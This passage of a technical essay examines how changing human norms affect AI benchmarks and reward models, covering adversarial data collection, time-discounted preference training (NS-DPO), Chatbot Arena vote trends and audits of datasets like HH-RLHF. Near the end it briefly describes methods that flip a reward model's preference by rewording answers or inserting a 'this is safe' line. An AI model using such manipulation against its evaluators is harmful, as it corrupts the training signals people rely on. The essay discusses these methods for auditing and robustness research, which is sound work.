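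A moral test would have the same problem. A chatbot that handles elaborate dilemmas but sometimes approves of plain cruelty is worse than one with the opposite weakness, but a test made only of items that fooled earlier models might not include cases of plain cruelty.

Adversarial selection can also be unfair to particular models. Suppose models X and Y each get 10% of ordinary items wrong, and their mistakes are independent. If the writers collect items that fool X, X scores 0% on the resulting test and Y scores 90%, although they are equally accurate on ordinary items. A later model that resembles X will also tend to score badly.

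Kiela and colleagues concede much of this. They call unnatural data "a real risk" and admit that no one can allow for models that don't exist yet. Their remedies are practical:

- Writers can start from real sentences. In Dynabench's sentiment task, people who edited an actual product or service review produced more varied text than people who wrote from scratch.
- Writers can try to fool several different models at once, so that the test depends less on the quirks of any one.
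- Developers can test on all the rounds and on good static benchmarks as well, because a model may forget what earlier rounds taught it.
- Developers can train on a mix of adversarial and ordinary data. In one question-answering study, training on adversarial data alone made models worse on ordinary questions, and training on both avoided that.

A team that follows all of these remedies answers the objection reasonably well, but the adversarial items are then only one part of its test. That seems the right role for them, because they are good at revealing a weakness, while a random sample of ordinary items better shows how often it matters. Shirali and colleagues also cite experiments in which adversarial collection didn't necessarily make models more accurate or robust.

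Results are hard to compare when the test keeps changing. Kiela and colleagues respond that machine translation researchers already accept that scores from different years' competitions aren't comparable. That works when people only want to know which system is best this year, but anyone asking whether models have moved closer to public opinion since 2021 needs scores that can be compared across versions.

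An item in ANLI, an adversarial dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, cost about a dollar to write and check, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for similar items in two ordinary datasets. Kiela and colleagues expect the price to rise as models get harder to fool, but they argue that a longer-lasting test could still be good value.

### Letting software write the items

Software can produce new items far more cheaply than people can. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), a survey of tests that change, measures this as the amount of new data a method produces per unit of cost, relative to the size of the original dataset. It groups the tests by how they get their items. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, for instance, use a time cutoff to select material too recent for models to have seen in training, while DyVal and S3Eval generate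 items by rule.

These methods suit subjects where a program can work out the answer. A rule can generate a new sum along with its solution, but no rule can calculate whether most people today think it's wrong to read a partner's messages. The survey rates the tests on six qualities: correctness, scalability, collision (overlap between versions), stable complexity, diversity and interpretability. Only correctness could cover outdated moral verdicts, and only if someone has current verdicts to compare them with.

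Some tests of values use a language model to write the items. GETA, from 2024, tests models for bias, toxicity and unethical answers. It borrows from adaptive exams, which give each candidate harder or easier questions depending on the answers so far, but it generates its questions instead of picking them from a fixed stock, as such exams normally do. A statistical model estimates how hard each item is and how well the tested model conforms to the value in question, and the generator then aims for items near the limit of what the tested model can handle. The developers report that GETA's scores agree better with models' behaviour on unseen items than scores from static benchmarks do.

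AdAEM, from 2025, compares the values that models express rather than marking their answers right or wrong. It uses a psychological theory that sorts human values into basic types such as security and achievement. Starting from general topics, it repeatedly rewrites questions and keeps those that a varied group of models answers in clearly different ways. The models come from several cultures and periods, so the method can pick up recent controversies that an older questionnaire would miss.

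Both methods deal with leakage and saturation, but neither requires asking people what they currently think of an item. AdAEM comes closer to current affairs, but it finds subjects on which models disagree, so it can miss a subject on which people have changed their minds while the models all still agree. Tests that generate thousands of items usually also need software to assess the answers, and that software learned its standards from data that was itself collected at a particular time.

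### Who judges the new items

New items can't bring a test up to date if a fixed guideline or judge model decides the right answers, as with AILuminate's new prompts. People who write and check items can bring current judgments into a test, even if nobody planned it, if they give their own opinions.

Suppose the public has reversed its judgment on subjects that make up 5% of ordinary items, and every model also makes plain mistakes on 2% of the rest. A dynamic test then collects only the items that count as errors.

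| Standard for the right answer | Model in the loop | What the collected errors are |
|---|---|---|
| People's current opinions | Follows the old norms | 72% outdated verdicts, 28% plain mistakes |
| People's current opinions | Follows current norms | Plain mistakes only |
| Old guideline or old judge model | Follows the old norms | Plain mistakes only |
| Old guideline or old judge model | Follows current norms | 72% current verdicts marked as wrong, 28% plain mistakes |

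The 72% comes from dividing 5 by 6.9, since plain mistakes on 2% of the other 95 items add 1.9. In the first row, dynamic collection works very well. The affected items rise from one in twenty to nearly three quarters of the new data, and retraining on that data brings the model up to date. In the last row, the same process trains the model back towards the old norms, and does so faster than a static benchmark would, because it keeps collecting more of the kind of items the model gets "wrong".

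The problem in the third row is the hardest to notice. The model and the judge follow the same outdated standard, so the test finds only plain mistakes and the error rate falls with each round. The team would see steady progress on fresh items and have no reason to suspect the standard. An adaptive test like GETA would miss the same problem if an old classifier marked the answers.

The first row also has limits. Writers have to think of the reversed subjects themselves, without guidance on where to look. The test would show that the model disagrees with people now, but not that their views have changed, because nobody judged the new items earlier.

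### The old items are still there

Adding a new round doesn't update the earlier ones. Checkers review an item soon after someone writes it, but they don't normally review it again. Kiela and colleagues recommend, with good reason, testing on all rounds, so every outdated label still counts toward the score.

They also suggest that older rounds might count for less. For example, a test might have four yearly rounds of equal size, with 6%, 4%, 2% and 0% of the labels now out of date, from oldest to newest. A model that matches current opinion perfectly scores 97% if all rounds count equally, and 98.5% if each round has half the weight of the next. The discount halves the penalty but also reduces the weight of the 94% of first-round labels that still hold. Correcting the outdated labels would remove the penalty and keep the valid labels at full weight.

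Kiela and colleagues note that words and phrases change meaning over time, and suggest that Dynabench could be used to study these shifts. Their proposal was about language, not moral opinion, and the four tasks they launched with weren't designed to test it.

### Adding a measure of norm drift

A dynamic test could track norm drift while keeping its main method. In each round, the team would mix some anchor items from earlier rounds into the new items that people check. The checkers shouldn't see the anchor items' old labels. Dynabench usually has checkers judge whether an existing label is correct, and people may accept a label that they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

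As in any re-collection, some of the anchor items should come from a random sample, in this case of ordinary text. The items writers collect depend on the model they are trying to fool. Without the random sample, a team might see more reversals in one round only because writers trying to fool a different model had moved towards more disputed subjects.

Where a guideline determines the label, annotators can record both what it requires for each anchor item and what they think themselves. If only their own view changes over the years, opinion has shifted. If their answer about the guideline changes after the team edits the instructions, the edit is the likely cause. This is another reason to save the guideline's version with each judgment, which a platform like Dynabench could do automatically.

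Having people judge anchor items adds little to the cost of writing adversarial items. Vidgen and colleagues paid their annotators £16 an hour. If ten people each judged 500 anchor items at 20 seconds per item, the work would take about 28 hours in total and cost around £450. A round of 10,000 new items at ANLI's price of a dollar each would cost $10,000. Recruiting people of different ages would cost more, but 20 annotators under 40 can't represent the public.

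Tests with a judge model need the same check on the judge. The team can draw a random sample of the new items and answers, have a fresh group of people assess them, and record how often the judge agrees with the majority. With 500 answers each time, a fall in agreement from 95% to 91% would be just outside the margin of error of about 3 points. Such a fall wouldn't prove norm drift, because the new items may be harder to judge. The team would also need to keep the first 500 answers and have people assess them again, since those haven't changed.

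## Training reward models on dated preferences

Reward models need fresh judgments when the chatbot in training has changed so much that its answers are unlike any that people compared, or when people would now choose differently between the same two answers. AI companies already collect new preference pairs regularly, but mostly because their chatbots have changed.

### New answers or new preferences

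A reward model learns from a particular set of answers. If those answers were short and plain, and the chatbot later starts writing long ones full of headings, the reward model has to score a kind of text it was never trained on, and its mistakes then affect the chatbot's training.

According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators compared more than 1.4 million pairs of answers for Meta's Llama 2 chatbots, working in weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, the team collected pairs written by the latest chatbot, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on unfamiliar answers. The team trained five successive versions this way. It also kept older public preference data in the training set, since it had seen no harm from doing so.

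The practice hasn't changed much since. Lambert writes that preference pairs should come from the current family of models, and that vendors deliver them in weekly batches, over about six weeks for a typical contract. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so outsiders usually can't tell how old the judgments behind a reward model are. When Meta trained Llama 3 to interpret images, it kept only recent batches of pairs and dropped those from models that differed too much from the current one, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It did this to keep up with changes in the model's answers, not in people's opinions.

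In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) give unusually detailed figures on how reward models age. They built AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and each time a batch of preference pairs arrived, they trained a new reward model on it and all earlier batches. The table shows how often each reward model picked the answer annotators preferred in existing conversations (guessing would score 50%).

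| Training data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model lost 15 points within a month. Reward models scored close to chance, 50% to 55%, on later batches of pairs from live chats.

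Changing preferences are an unlikely cause. People's tastes rarely shift that much in a month, and a gradual shift should have made the September model worse on the December batch than on the October one. The December model also does as well on the September batch as the September model did. If people had started to make opposite choices between similar answers, training on the newer pairs should have lowered accuracy on the older ones. New prompts and new kinds of answer are a better explanation. Nie and colleagues think the batches are compatible because the annotation guidelines stayed nearly constant. But their annotators judged how engaging an answer was, so the figures are weak evidence about moral opinion.

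A team that sees a drop like this can find the cause by asking people to judge some of the old pairs again. If they mostly repeat the old choices, the chatbot's answers have changed. If they reverse many more choices than people do when retested within days, preferences have probably changed too.

### Giving older pairs less weight

When preferences have changed, new pairs correct a reward model only slowly, because the old pairs stay in the training data and count just as much. Son and colleagues give older pairs less weight. They start by adding a date to the Bradley-Terry model:

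$$P(A \succ B \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,A,t) - r(x,B,t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time step in which somebody made the choice. The reward difference between the same two answers can now change from 2019 to 2026.

On its own, this equation is too flexible to be useful. It allows a separate set of rewards for every month, and one month rarely has enough pairs to estimate them. Son and colleagues therefore estimate only the rewards at the present time, $T$, and treat old choices as weaker evidence about them. A pair from time $t_i$ gets the weight $\gamma^{T-t_i-1}$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest pairs, from step $T-1$, have a weight of 1, and each further step back multiplies the weight by $\gamma$. Training then looks for the rewards that make this loss as small as possible:

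$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\, \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,a_i,T) - r(x_i,a_i',T)\big)$$

In each pair, $a_i$ is the answer the person preferred and $a_i'$ is the other one. If $\gamma$ is 1, this is the ordinary training loss for a reward model.

A developer could train a reward model with this loss and stop there. Son and colleagues instead apply the same weights to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO starts from the usual goal of training, which is to earn high rewards without moving far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the chatbot as it was before this stage. A constant $\tau$ sets the penalty for moving away. The language model $\pi$ that best meets this goal satisfies

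$$r(x,a,T) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x),$$

where $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the probability that it writes answer $a$ to prompt $x$, and $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. An answer's reward therefore corresponds to how much more likely training has made it. For two answers to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ is identical and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the weighted loss gives non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO:

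$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\, \log \sigma\!\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid x_i)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(a_i' \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i' \mid x_i)}\right)$$

NS-DPO trains the model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely. The adjustment is larger when the model ranks the two answers in the wrong order, and smaller when the pair is old. NS-DPO takes no more computation than DPO, but it needs a date for every pair.

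A sliding window is a simpler alternative. It gives full weight to all pairs from the last $w$ steps and drops everything older.

### What a 5% monthly discount does

If each step is a month and $\gamma$ is 0.95, a pair loses half its weight in about 13.5 months. A 36-month-old pair has a weight of $0.95^{35}$, or about 0.17.

If the same number of pairs arrives every month, the weights of $n$ months add up to $(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$ times the weight of one fresh month. *Time-Varying Optimization for Streaming Data Via Temporal Weighting* (2025) uses the same sum to normalise discounted weights. With $\gamma = 0.95$, three years of pairs count as about 17 months of fresh data, and the total never exceeds 20 months however long the archive grows.

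| Monthly $\gamma$ | Months until a pair's weight halves | Weight at 36 months | Total weight of a long archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 0.03 | 10 months of fresh data |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 0.17 | 20 months |
| 0.98 | 34.3 | 0.49 | 50 months |
| 0.99 | 69.0 | 0.70 | 100 months |

Discounting works well on the earlier example, in which 80 of 100 labellers preferred answer $A$ in 2019 and only 20 of 100 did in 2026. Ordinary training on both batches gives a reward difference of zero. If each label's weight is multiplied by 0.95 every month, the 100 labels from 2019 together count as 1.4 labels after seven years, and the reward difference is about −1.33. Training on the 2026 labels alone would give −1.39.

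Discounting older pairs works less well soon after a change. Suppose pairs have arrived steadily for many years, and opinion on them suddenly switches from 80–20 to 20–80. A year later, the pairs from after the switch have only 46% of the total weight, so the reward model's ranking still matches the old majority. The ranking flips after 13.5 months. Without discounting, a team with ten years of older pairs would have to wait another ten years for it to flip.

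A 39-month sliding window is a fair comparison for discounting at 0.95, because the pairs have the same average age under both methods and random noise averages out equally well. One year after the switch, only 31% of the pairs in the window are new, so the window reacts more slowly than discounting. After 39 months, the window contains no outdated pairs, but under discounting outdated pairs still have about 14% of the weight.

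### Choosing the discount

Son and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between the trained model's expected reward and that of the best model for present preferences. With a suitable $\gamma$, the bound grows with the square root of the total drift and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of pairs. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many pairs, whereas standard methods for data without drift need only four times as many. The proof covers a simple class of models that score answers by a weighted sum of $d$ features, and it requires some data from every time step.

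The formula for $\gamma$ is

$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}}$$

where $T$ is the number of time steps and $B_T$ is an upper limit on how far the ideal model's parameters move over the whole period. In one artificial test, the team used 8 features and 100 time steps and moved the parameters by a distance of about 3.1, so the formula gives roughly 0.94.

The proof assumes that $B_T$ is known, which is the main obstacle to using the formula on real data. $B_T$ is a distance between model parameters, so opinion surveys don't provide it. A team could help estimate it by re-collecting labels for the same pairs, fitting the same small model to the old and new judgments, and measuring how far the parameters moved. The team would need to allow for noise, since the parameters would also move in a retest after a few days. This method would also miss opinions that changed and then changed back.

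A more practical approach is to hold out some of the newest pairs, train with several values of $\gamma$, and keep the value whose model predicts those pairs best. Theory gives only rough guidance. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025), which applies discounting to preferences that change between turns of a conversation, also finds that faster drift calls for a shorter memory. But when drift quadruples, the best memory length falls to a quarter in its analysis and to a half in the formula from Son and colleagues.

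### Experiments with simulated drift

In the artificial test, discounting and sliding windows both clearly beat ordinary DPO. Discounting reached its final accuracy in fewer training steps and worked for values of $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97, so a rough guess at $\gamma$ would have been enough. The sliding window was more sensitive to the choice of length.

Son and colleagues then trained the small chatbot Llama-2-7b on preference pairs spread over 100 simulated time steps. They measured how often the trained model favoured the answer preferred at the final step.

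| Material | How the team simulated drift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey questions on global issues | Blended US answers gradually into those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | NS-DPO above 60%, DPO around 55% |
| UltraFeedback, a set of chatbot answers | Took labels from one reward model, then from another after step 50, 65 or 80 | NS-DPO well ahead when nearly all labels flipped |
| Prompts that may invite harmful answers | Switched from a helpfulness score to a safety score, suddenly or gradually | NS-DPO more than 10 points ahead under gradual drift |

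The gap between NS-DPO and ordinary DPO was largest, at up to about 20 points, when most labels flipped shortly before the end, because ordinary DPO had then seen mostly outdated labels. When there was no drift, NS-DPO matched DPO, so discounting older labels did not hurt performance in that test.

The team also tried adding the time step to each prompt so that the model could learn how preferences depend on the date. This did not clearly improve on ordinary DPO. That may be because the test used step 101, which never appeared in training, and the model did not treat it as a continuation of the earlier numbers.

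None of these experiments tested real norm drift. The labels came from software or from surveys in different countries, so they didn't record anyone changing their mind. The simulated changes were also very large. On UltraFeedback, between 50% and 100% of the labels flipped, and NS-DPO did no better than DPO when the share was 70% or less. On the prompts that may invite harmful answers, NS-DPO was ahead at 70%. In the earlier hypothetical benchmark, only 6% of the judgments were reversed. A gain on so few items could easily disappear in an overall average, so a realistic test would have to score the reversed items separately.

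The team had another advantage over real developers, because it calculated $\gamma$ for the harmful-prompt data from the step at which the preferences changed. Under that rule, a change at step 80 gives a $\gamma$ of 0.77. A developer with real data wouldn't know when the change happened, or whether there had been one.

### Votes with real dates

The best evidence from dated human votes comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and pick a winner, call a tie or say that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It included only models whose versions stayed fixed, and compared votes on the same pairs of models over time.

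The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs of models that had plenty of votes in both years, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. Harder prompts and changes to the website didn't explain the rise. Visitors whom the team could track by network address also became harsher on the same pair of models. The share probably rose because people had got used to better chatbots.

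Their choices between the two answers were much steadier. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share fell in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes, but showed no trend in 2024. Comparisons alone would not have revealed the harsher standard, a limitation they share with Thurstone's crime scale.

A reward model that learns only from which answer won would therefore probably have gained little from discounting the 2024 votes by age. A model that learns which answers are acceptable would have been affected much more, since the standard for acceptability moved by around 20 points a year. Chen and colleagues removed most of this movement by measuring it on other unchanged models and correcting for it, which cut the average rise for 18 frequently judged models from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Developers who train on absolute ratings could do the same with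 a set of anchor answers.

The study concerns the quality of answers rather than moral norms. It also isn't a strict re-collection, because visitors wrote new prompts and the models wrote new answers. The stronger model's share is an average over all subjects, so opposite shifts in preference on different subjects could have cancelled out.

These votes can't be used to test NS-DPO because the public file contains no prompts or answers to train on. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) used 16,038 comparisons from the same website to test reward models, and notes that a team can repeat the collection at any time to reflect new models and changed preferences. But the prompts and answers would then be new as well as the votes, so the team couldn't tell which of them caused a lower score. No published experiment seems to have tested NS-DPO on real choices collected over several years.

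### What discounting loses

Discounting by age treats every judgment as equally likely to go out of date. A pair about hurting pets loses weight as fast as one about abortion, although opinion on the first is far more settled. For a stable judgment, old pairs are as good as new ones, so discounting them only adds noise. With ten years of steady data and a $\gamma$ of 0.95, the margin of error on such a judgment is about 1.75 times as wide as with equal weights.

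Discounting older pairs can affect rare subjects more. Suppose a dataset has 200 pairs about organ donation, all five years old. If a pair's weight is multiplied by 0.95 each month, these count as about ten fresh pairs, so they have little influence on a model that learns from many thousands of others. Yet nobody has shown that these judgments are wrong, and there are no newer ones to replace them. One remedy would be to measure a pair's age from the newest pair on the same subject. The organ-donation pairs would then keep their full weight until someone collected new ones.

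The Llama 2 team had a similar problem with model-written answers. When it trained the third version of the chatbot only on answers sampled from the second, the chatbot got worse at writing rhymes. Adding the best answers from all earlier rounds fixed this.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes software meant to forget only the preferences that have changed. The software chooses which of 21 language models should answer each user, and the user then rates the answer. When a prediction is unusually far off for that user, the software lowers its confidence about the features of that answer and keeps its confidence in everything else. For example, someone who starts to prefer longer answers may still want the same level of formality. In tests with 1,500 users, this method beat discounting and sliding windows by 3 to 10 points, though the researchers again simulated the drift,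 this time by flipping some users' preferences. The method also needs a rating after every answer, which teams that train reward models on stored pairs don't have. Those teams could do something similar by re-collecting anchor pairs on each subject and discounting old data only where preferences have changed.

Another approach is to keep training the same model on new preferences as they arrive. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) reports on training a model for helpfulness and then harmlessness, or the reverse. After the second stage, accuracy on the earlier goal was still above the neutral level, at 61.4% in one order and 55.4% in the other. *COPR* (2024) proposes reducing forgetting by keeping the model close to the best versions from earlier stages. That makes sense if the old preferences still hold, but it also protects any that are outdated, so somebody has to decide which ones to keep.

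Retraining may not always be necessary. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes giving a model a few examples of recent choices, from which it infers current preferences. This would be quick, but a few examples can cover only a few subjects.

A team could also learn the weights from data instead of setting them by age. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) start with a small set of trusted pairs. They calculate how a slight change in each training pair's weight would affect the reward model's error on the trusted set, adjust the weights to reduce that error, and repeat. With 155,577 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, this lowered the test loss on science, mathematics and coding questions by 15% compared with equal weights.

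For norm drift, the trusted set would consist of recent judgments, and old pairs that still help predict them would keep their weight. Driss and colleagues tested the method on differences in subject and quality, not on changes over time. One version calculates a pair's weight from features of the text, and it would probably need the date as an extra feature to tell an old verdict from a new one on the same subject. Because the weights can't go below zero, the method can remove the influence of an outdated choice but can't reverse it. The model learns the current choice only if people have judged that pair, or one like it, again.

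## Auditing a reward model trained on old preferences

Giving old preference pairs less weight helps only if preferences have changed, and a developer with a finished reward model usually doesn't know whether they have. To audit the model, the developer traces the training data and its dates, then gathers pairs on which the majority preference has since reversed, along with control pairs on which it hasn't. If the reward model does badly mainly on the reversed pairs, the developer retrains it or reweights the old data, and then tests it again.

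### How old the judgments are

HH-RLHF (HH for "helpful and harmless") is a public preference dataset from Anthropic. The paper that describes it, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, appeared in April 2022, so the judgments in the dataset were at least four and a half years old by October 2026. The paper reports about 162,000 comparisons. In the roughly 44,000 that concern harm, crowd workers tried to provoke the chatbot and picked the more harmful of its two answers.

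Anthropic largely let the workers follow their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. The labels therefore record those workers' judgments at the time, which can become outdated as norms change. At one stage, roughly 20 workers in the United States had produced about 80% of the data.

Other public sets are of similar age. Meta's team compared its own data with several of them in *Llama 2*. Going by their publication dates, the judgments are at least this old:

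| Dataset | Published | Minimum age in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Summarize | 2020 | 5.8 years |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 2021 | 4.8 years |
| HH-RLHF | April 2022 | 4.5 years |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 2022 | 3.8 years |

Some collections are better dated. The datasheet in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) says that between November 2021 and June 2022 Anthropic gathered a separate set of conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave.

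By 2024, HH-RLHF had at least 109,200 downloads and had been used to train or fine-tune more than 156 models, according to *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024). The model count includes models of every kind, and neither figure shows how many reward models from 2025 or 2026 still depend on the dataset.

Newer open reward models are often trained on large mixtures of preference data, which makes the age of any one judgment hard to trace. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes eight reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs, which the team selected from 40 million pairs in more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face. People rechecked some of the labels, and language models rechecked many more. In the automatic stage, the team kept an existing label without rechecking it if their own reward model was confident enough about it. A single file can therefore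 mix new human labels with labels from language models that learned from older human ones.

Liu and colleagues also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a leaderboard for reward models, used the same base model or very similar training data. If that data is outdated on some subject, most of the leading open models will probably share the error, and comparing them won't reveal it.

According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference are the largest recent sets of human preferences released for models. Much less is public about commercial systems, so usually only the company could do the audit.

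### What published audits look for

Researchers have published several methods for examining preference data and reward models. None was designed to measure norm drift, but parts of them could help.

Obi and colleagues developed Value Imprint to show which human values a preference dataset contains. They drew up seven groups of values from articles in nine journals, mostly in philosophy, and five researchers assigned 6,501 entries from HH-RLHF to those groups. Information seeking accounted for 37% of the entries and wisdom or knowledge for 31%, while justice and the rights of humans and animals accounted for only 3.1%. They then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. People checked 500 of the classifier's labels and found 84% correct.

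The method can't detect a reversed preference, because it counts the chosen and rejected answers together. If someone swapped the two answers in every pair, a reward model trained on the dataset would learn the opposite preferences, but the dataset's profile of values would be the same. An auditor could instead classify the chosen and rejected answers separately, batch by batch, to see whether people had become more likely to choose answers that stress, for example, fairness. The classifier can also help find pairs on moral subjects, which are scarce in HH-RLHF.

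A different method tests the reward model directly. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or word fragment that a model handles as one unit, and these models have about 128,000 or 256,000 of them. The scores rank all the answers from best to worst without anyone having to label them.

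To compare such rankings with human views, the team used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. Visitors had cast about 1.8 million votes on some 7,500 things, people and concepts. The average Kendall correlation between the models and the visitors was 0.29, meaning they put about 65% of pairs in the same order. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78% of pairs. The models ranked "Black people" about 6,600th on average, while visitors ranked the term around 200th.

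Christian and colleagues suggest that the last result came from training models to be harmless, so it may not reflect an outdated prejudice. If a term often appears in hateful text that raters reject, a reward model may learn to score the term itself low, and newer judgments of the same kind of text could have the same effect. The website's visitors aren't a representative sample, and its ranking combines votes from different dates. With separate rankings for each year, an auditor could look for concepts that people had moved up or down while the reward model's scores still matched the older order.

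### Finding pairs that have reversed

To build the reversed pairs, an auditor needs to know what most people preferred in each period. HH-RLHF doesn't show what most people preferred for individual pairs in the earlier period, because it records only the choice of the worker who was holding the conversation.

That choice often differed from the majority's. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. If researchers and workers were equally likely to pick the majority answer and chose independently, each picked it about 75% of the time, since $0.755^2 + 0.245^2 \approx 0.63$. About a quarter of the recorded choices would then have contradicted the majority from the start.

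Suppose the true majority has since reversed on 6% of pairs. An auditor who compares the recorded choices with an accurate new majority will find a mismatch on about 28% of pairs, but only one in six of those mismatches will reflect a real reversal. The others will be choices that were already in the minority when they were recorded.

Starting from data with many old judgments per item is safer, as is counting a pair as reversed only if there was a clear majority both times, such as 33 of 50 raters. But if 6% of pairs have reversed, the auditor must recheck about 3,300 to find 200, which takes nearly 2,800 hours at 50 judgments per pair and a minute per judgment. To reduce this, ten raters could judge every pair first, and the other 40 could judge only the pairs on which the ten didn't clearly side with the old majority. If 15% of pairs go through to the second pass, the work falls to about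 a third.

A cheaper method uses opinion surveys. The auditor picks a question that pollsters asked in both periods and on which the majority changed sides, then writes a prompt with two answers that take opposite positions but are otherwise alike. Control pairs come from questions on which the majority stayed the same. Current raters should still judge all the pairs, since people might prefer an answer for its tone rather than its position.

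The control pairs need to match the reversed ones in length, subject and how strongly current raters agree. Otherwise, the reward model may do worse on the reversed pairs only because they are harder.

### A reward model that scores 75% and 25%

In a hypothetical audit with 200 pairs of each kind, the reward model agrees with current raters on 75% of the control pairs but only 25% of the reversed pairs.

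The model matches current raters on only 50 of the 200 reversed pairs. Guessing would match them on about 100, and on between 86 and 114 in 95% of cases. A generally weak model wouldn't score this far below chance, so this one must have learned something that systematically favors the answers current raters reject.

Because the majority on these pairs has reversed, a model that agrees with current raters 25% of the time agrees with the earlier ones 75% of the time. The model therefore predicts the old majority about as well on reversed pairs as on control pairs, as one would expect if it had learned the old preferences moderately well and had not learned about the change.

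The same reasoning gives a formula for mixed cases. Let $a$ be the agreement on control pairs, $r$ the agreement on reversed pairs, and $s$ the share of reversed pairs on which the model has learned the current preference. If the model makes ordinary mistakes equally often on both kinds of pair,

$$r = s\,a + (1-s)(1-a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{r + a - 1}{2a - 1}.$$

| Control pairs | Reversed pairs | $s$ | Likely explanation |
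|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 100% | The model has learned current preferences |
| 75% | 50% | 50% | It has learned a mixture, or is undecided |
| 75% | 25% | 0% | It has learned the old preferences |
| 52% | 50% | Too uncertain to estimate | The model is weak in general |

With 200 pairs of each kind, the estimate of $s$ in the third row has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the model may follow current raters on up to a sixth of the reversed pairs.

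### Other causes of the same result

The pattern is good evidence of outdated preferences, but other things can produce it.

A reward model tested on pairs from its training data may repeat the choices recorded there. If it does, and the auditor has picked the pairs on which those choices contradict current raters, the model will score low even if opinion never changed and the original worker was just in the minority. The auditor should therefore test the model on pairs it wasn't trained on.

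A reward model can change its preference when someone rewords the answers without changing their meaning. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a method that finds the words that affect the score most, has GPT-4o replace them with equivalents, and repeats until the preference flips. Another method adds a warning to the better answer and a line saying "this is safe" to the worse one. Because these methods search for failures, they don't show how often ordinary rewording has the same effect. An auditor can check by writing each pair in three or four ways and seeing whether the preference stays the same.

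**Inconsistent raters.** Random slips by the original raters would pull the model's agreement towards 50%, not below it. But raters' slips may be biased in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often give ratings without a settled preference. In one dataset, someone rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

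Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built *PluriHarms* by asking 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the raters gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. If a team keeps inconsistent raters in one round and drops them in the next, its labels will become stricter even though nobody has changed their mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix suggests a smaller effect. It describes repeated samples of five raters and lists 17 flipped verdicts for the consistent half and 11 for the inconsistent half, each compared with the full group. Out of 150 prompts, 17 is 11.3%. Both counts together come to 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the two comparisons. Keeping a random half of the raters would also flip some close calls, so only the flips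 beyond that number would be due to inconsistency.

PluriHarms also has a problem with how it measures inconsistency. It compares how much a person's ratings vary among prompts on the same theme with how much they vary among random sets of prompts. But the prompts range from harmless to plainly harmful by design, so someone who carefully distinguished mild requests about weapons from dangerous ones could count as inconsistent, while someone who gave them all a rating of 90 would not.

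Repeating some items for the same rater is a more direct check because it gives the retest flip rate in each round. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items adds about $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. They found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predict who will be inconsistent, so screening raters in advance can't replace the repeats. They acknowledge that it is still an open question whether removing inconsistent raters improves reward models.

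Raters who have read distressing text for hours may choose differently from raters who have just started. If a whole team works under the same strain, the effect won't average out, and a reward model could learn it as a preference. This is a hypothesis, but a plausible one for the harm comparisons in HH-RLHF, where workers spent their conversations provoking harmful answers. Teams that record the time of each judgment can compare choices from the beginning and end of a shift.

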